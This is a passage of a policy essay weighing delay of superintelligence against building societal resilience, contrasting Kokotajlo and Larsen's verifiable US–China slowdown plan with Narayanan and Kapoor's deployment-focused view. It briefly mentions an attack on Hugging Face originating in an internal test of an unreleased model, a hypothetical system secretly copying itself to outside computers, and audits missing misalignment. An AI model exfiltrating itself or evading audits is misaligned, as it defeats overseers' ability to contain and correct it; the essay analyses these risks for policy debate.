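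The signatories emphasize different things. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, who is on leave at Anthropic, thinks societies may have only a few years to adapt. Michael Spence, a Nobel laureate, stresses how uncertain the size and timing of the effects are. Daron Acemoglu, another laureate, wants to redirect AI so that it benefits workers and society. A person who expects rapid upheaval and one who doesn't know what will happen can both want better research and institutions.

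The economists have found a practical aim that people with quite different expectations can support. But someone who worries only about wages and someone who worries about human survival could both sign on to it, so the signatures are little evidence of whether people concerned about a catastrophe and skeptics could agree on measures against one.

### Delay or resilience

Agreement is harder to reach when a measure places large burdens on people who doubt that it is needed. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a burdensome policy needs an especially good explanation when it affects some people much more heavily than others, as limits on open AI models would.

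In July 2026, eight months after the common ground essay, Kokotajlo, Larsen and four co-authors proposed such a costly measure. Axios' *First look* describes their plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, and companies in several countries would develop AI gradually instead of racing in secret. The companies would disclose everything except their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Kokotajlo argues that a delay would give society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it would create, though he and his co-authors know that governments may not listen.

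Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient, meaning able to adapt to harms that nobody foresaw. They argue that AI causes benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. Companies, institutions and governments have many opportunities to intervene between development and deployment, so rapid growth in AI's abilities is less worrying. Narayanan and Kapoor also think it isn't especially hard to control AI without solving alignment.

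Much therefore depends on whether an AI system can do serious damage before its developer releases it. The attack on Hugging Face counts against Narayanan and Kapoor on this point, because it began during an internal test and one of the models was unreleased. They could reply that people detected and contained the attack, and that better security at both companies would have made it harder. That is a fair defence of resilience against today's systems, but Kokotajlo and Larsen fear a system that nobody could contain, so the containment of a weaker one can't reassure them much.

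A skeptic who doesn't expect superintelligence before 2040 may still have a reason to oppose delaying it until then. A government can delay it only by restricting the research that might lead to it, so the skeptic would expect the delay to prevent useful discoveries without making anyone safer.

Resilience can also appeal to people who take the prospect of AGI seriously. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, worry about an all-out race in which each country expects that whoever reaches AGI first will gain a lasting advantage. They hope greater resilience will deter conflict without disrupting American technological progress. Narayanan and Kapoor could support some of the same defences for different reasons. Kokotajlo and Larsen could too, but would not accept them as a substitute for delay.

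### Whether a vague agreement can still produce evidence

Critics can object that joint statements succeed only because their wording hides the dispute. "Deliberately pace" could mean a short wait for a safety test or a ten-year treaty. The common ground essay is more specific, but it leaves out what should happen if auditors find a dangerous system. Among its five authors, Kokotajlo might want to halt training, while Narayanan might want the company to restrict what the system can do once people use it. They would then have to argue about what the danger is, which the agreement had let them avoid.

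Supporters can reply that such agreements may create institutions that produce better evidence. For example, evaluators need access to AI systems to answer the replication and shutdown question, which mattered to both sides in 2023. Companies could also report how much AI speeds up their own research, which outsiders can now only guess. Narayanan and Kapoor have been planning to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early warning system for abilities that could transform the real world. The five people who wrote the common ground essay are also working on measures that would show which side's predictions are coming true.

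This reply is convincing when an audit finds a problem. If independent auditors caught a system secretly copying itself to outside computers, few skeptics could dismiss it as speculation. But both sides already agree that evaluations often miss misalignment, so a clean audit would settle less. It could reassure Narayanan and leave Kokotajlo almost as worried as before.

Even Narayanan and Kapoor expect the measures that both sides support to be very hard to put into practice, and they see little hope for more radical ones if governments can't achieve these. The two sides could make the next agreement more useful by deciding, before any audit begins, which findings would justify restricting a system and which would justify lifting the restriction.
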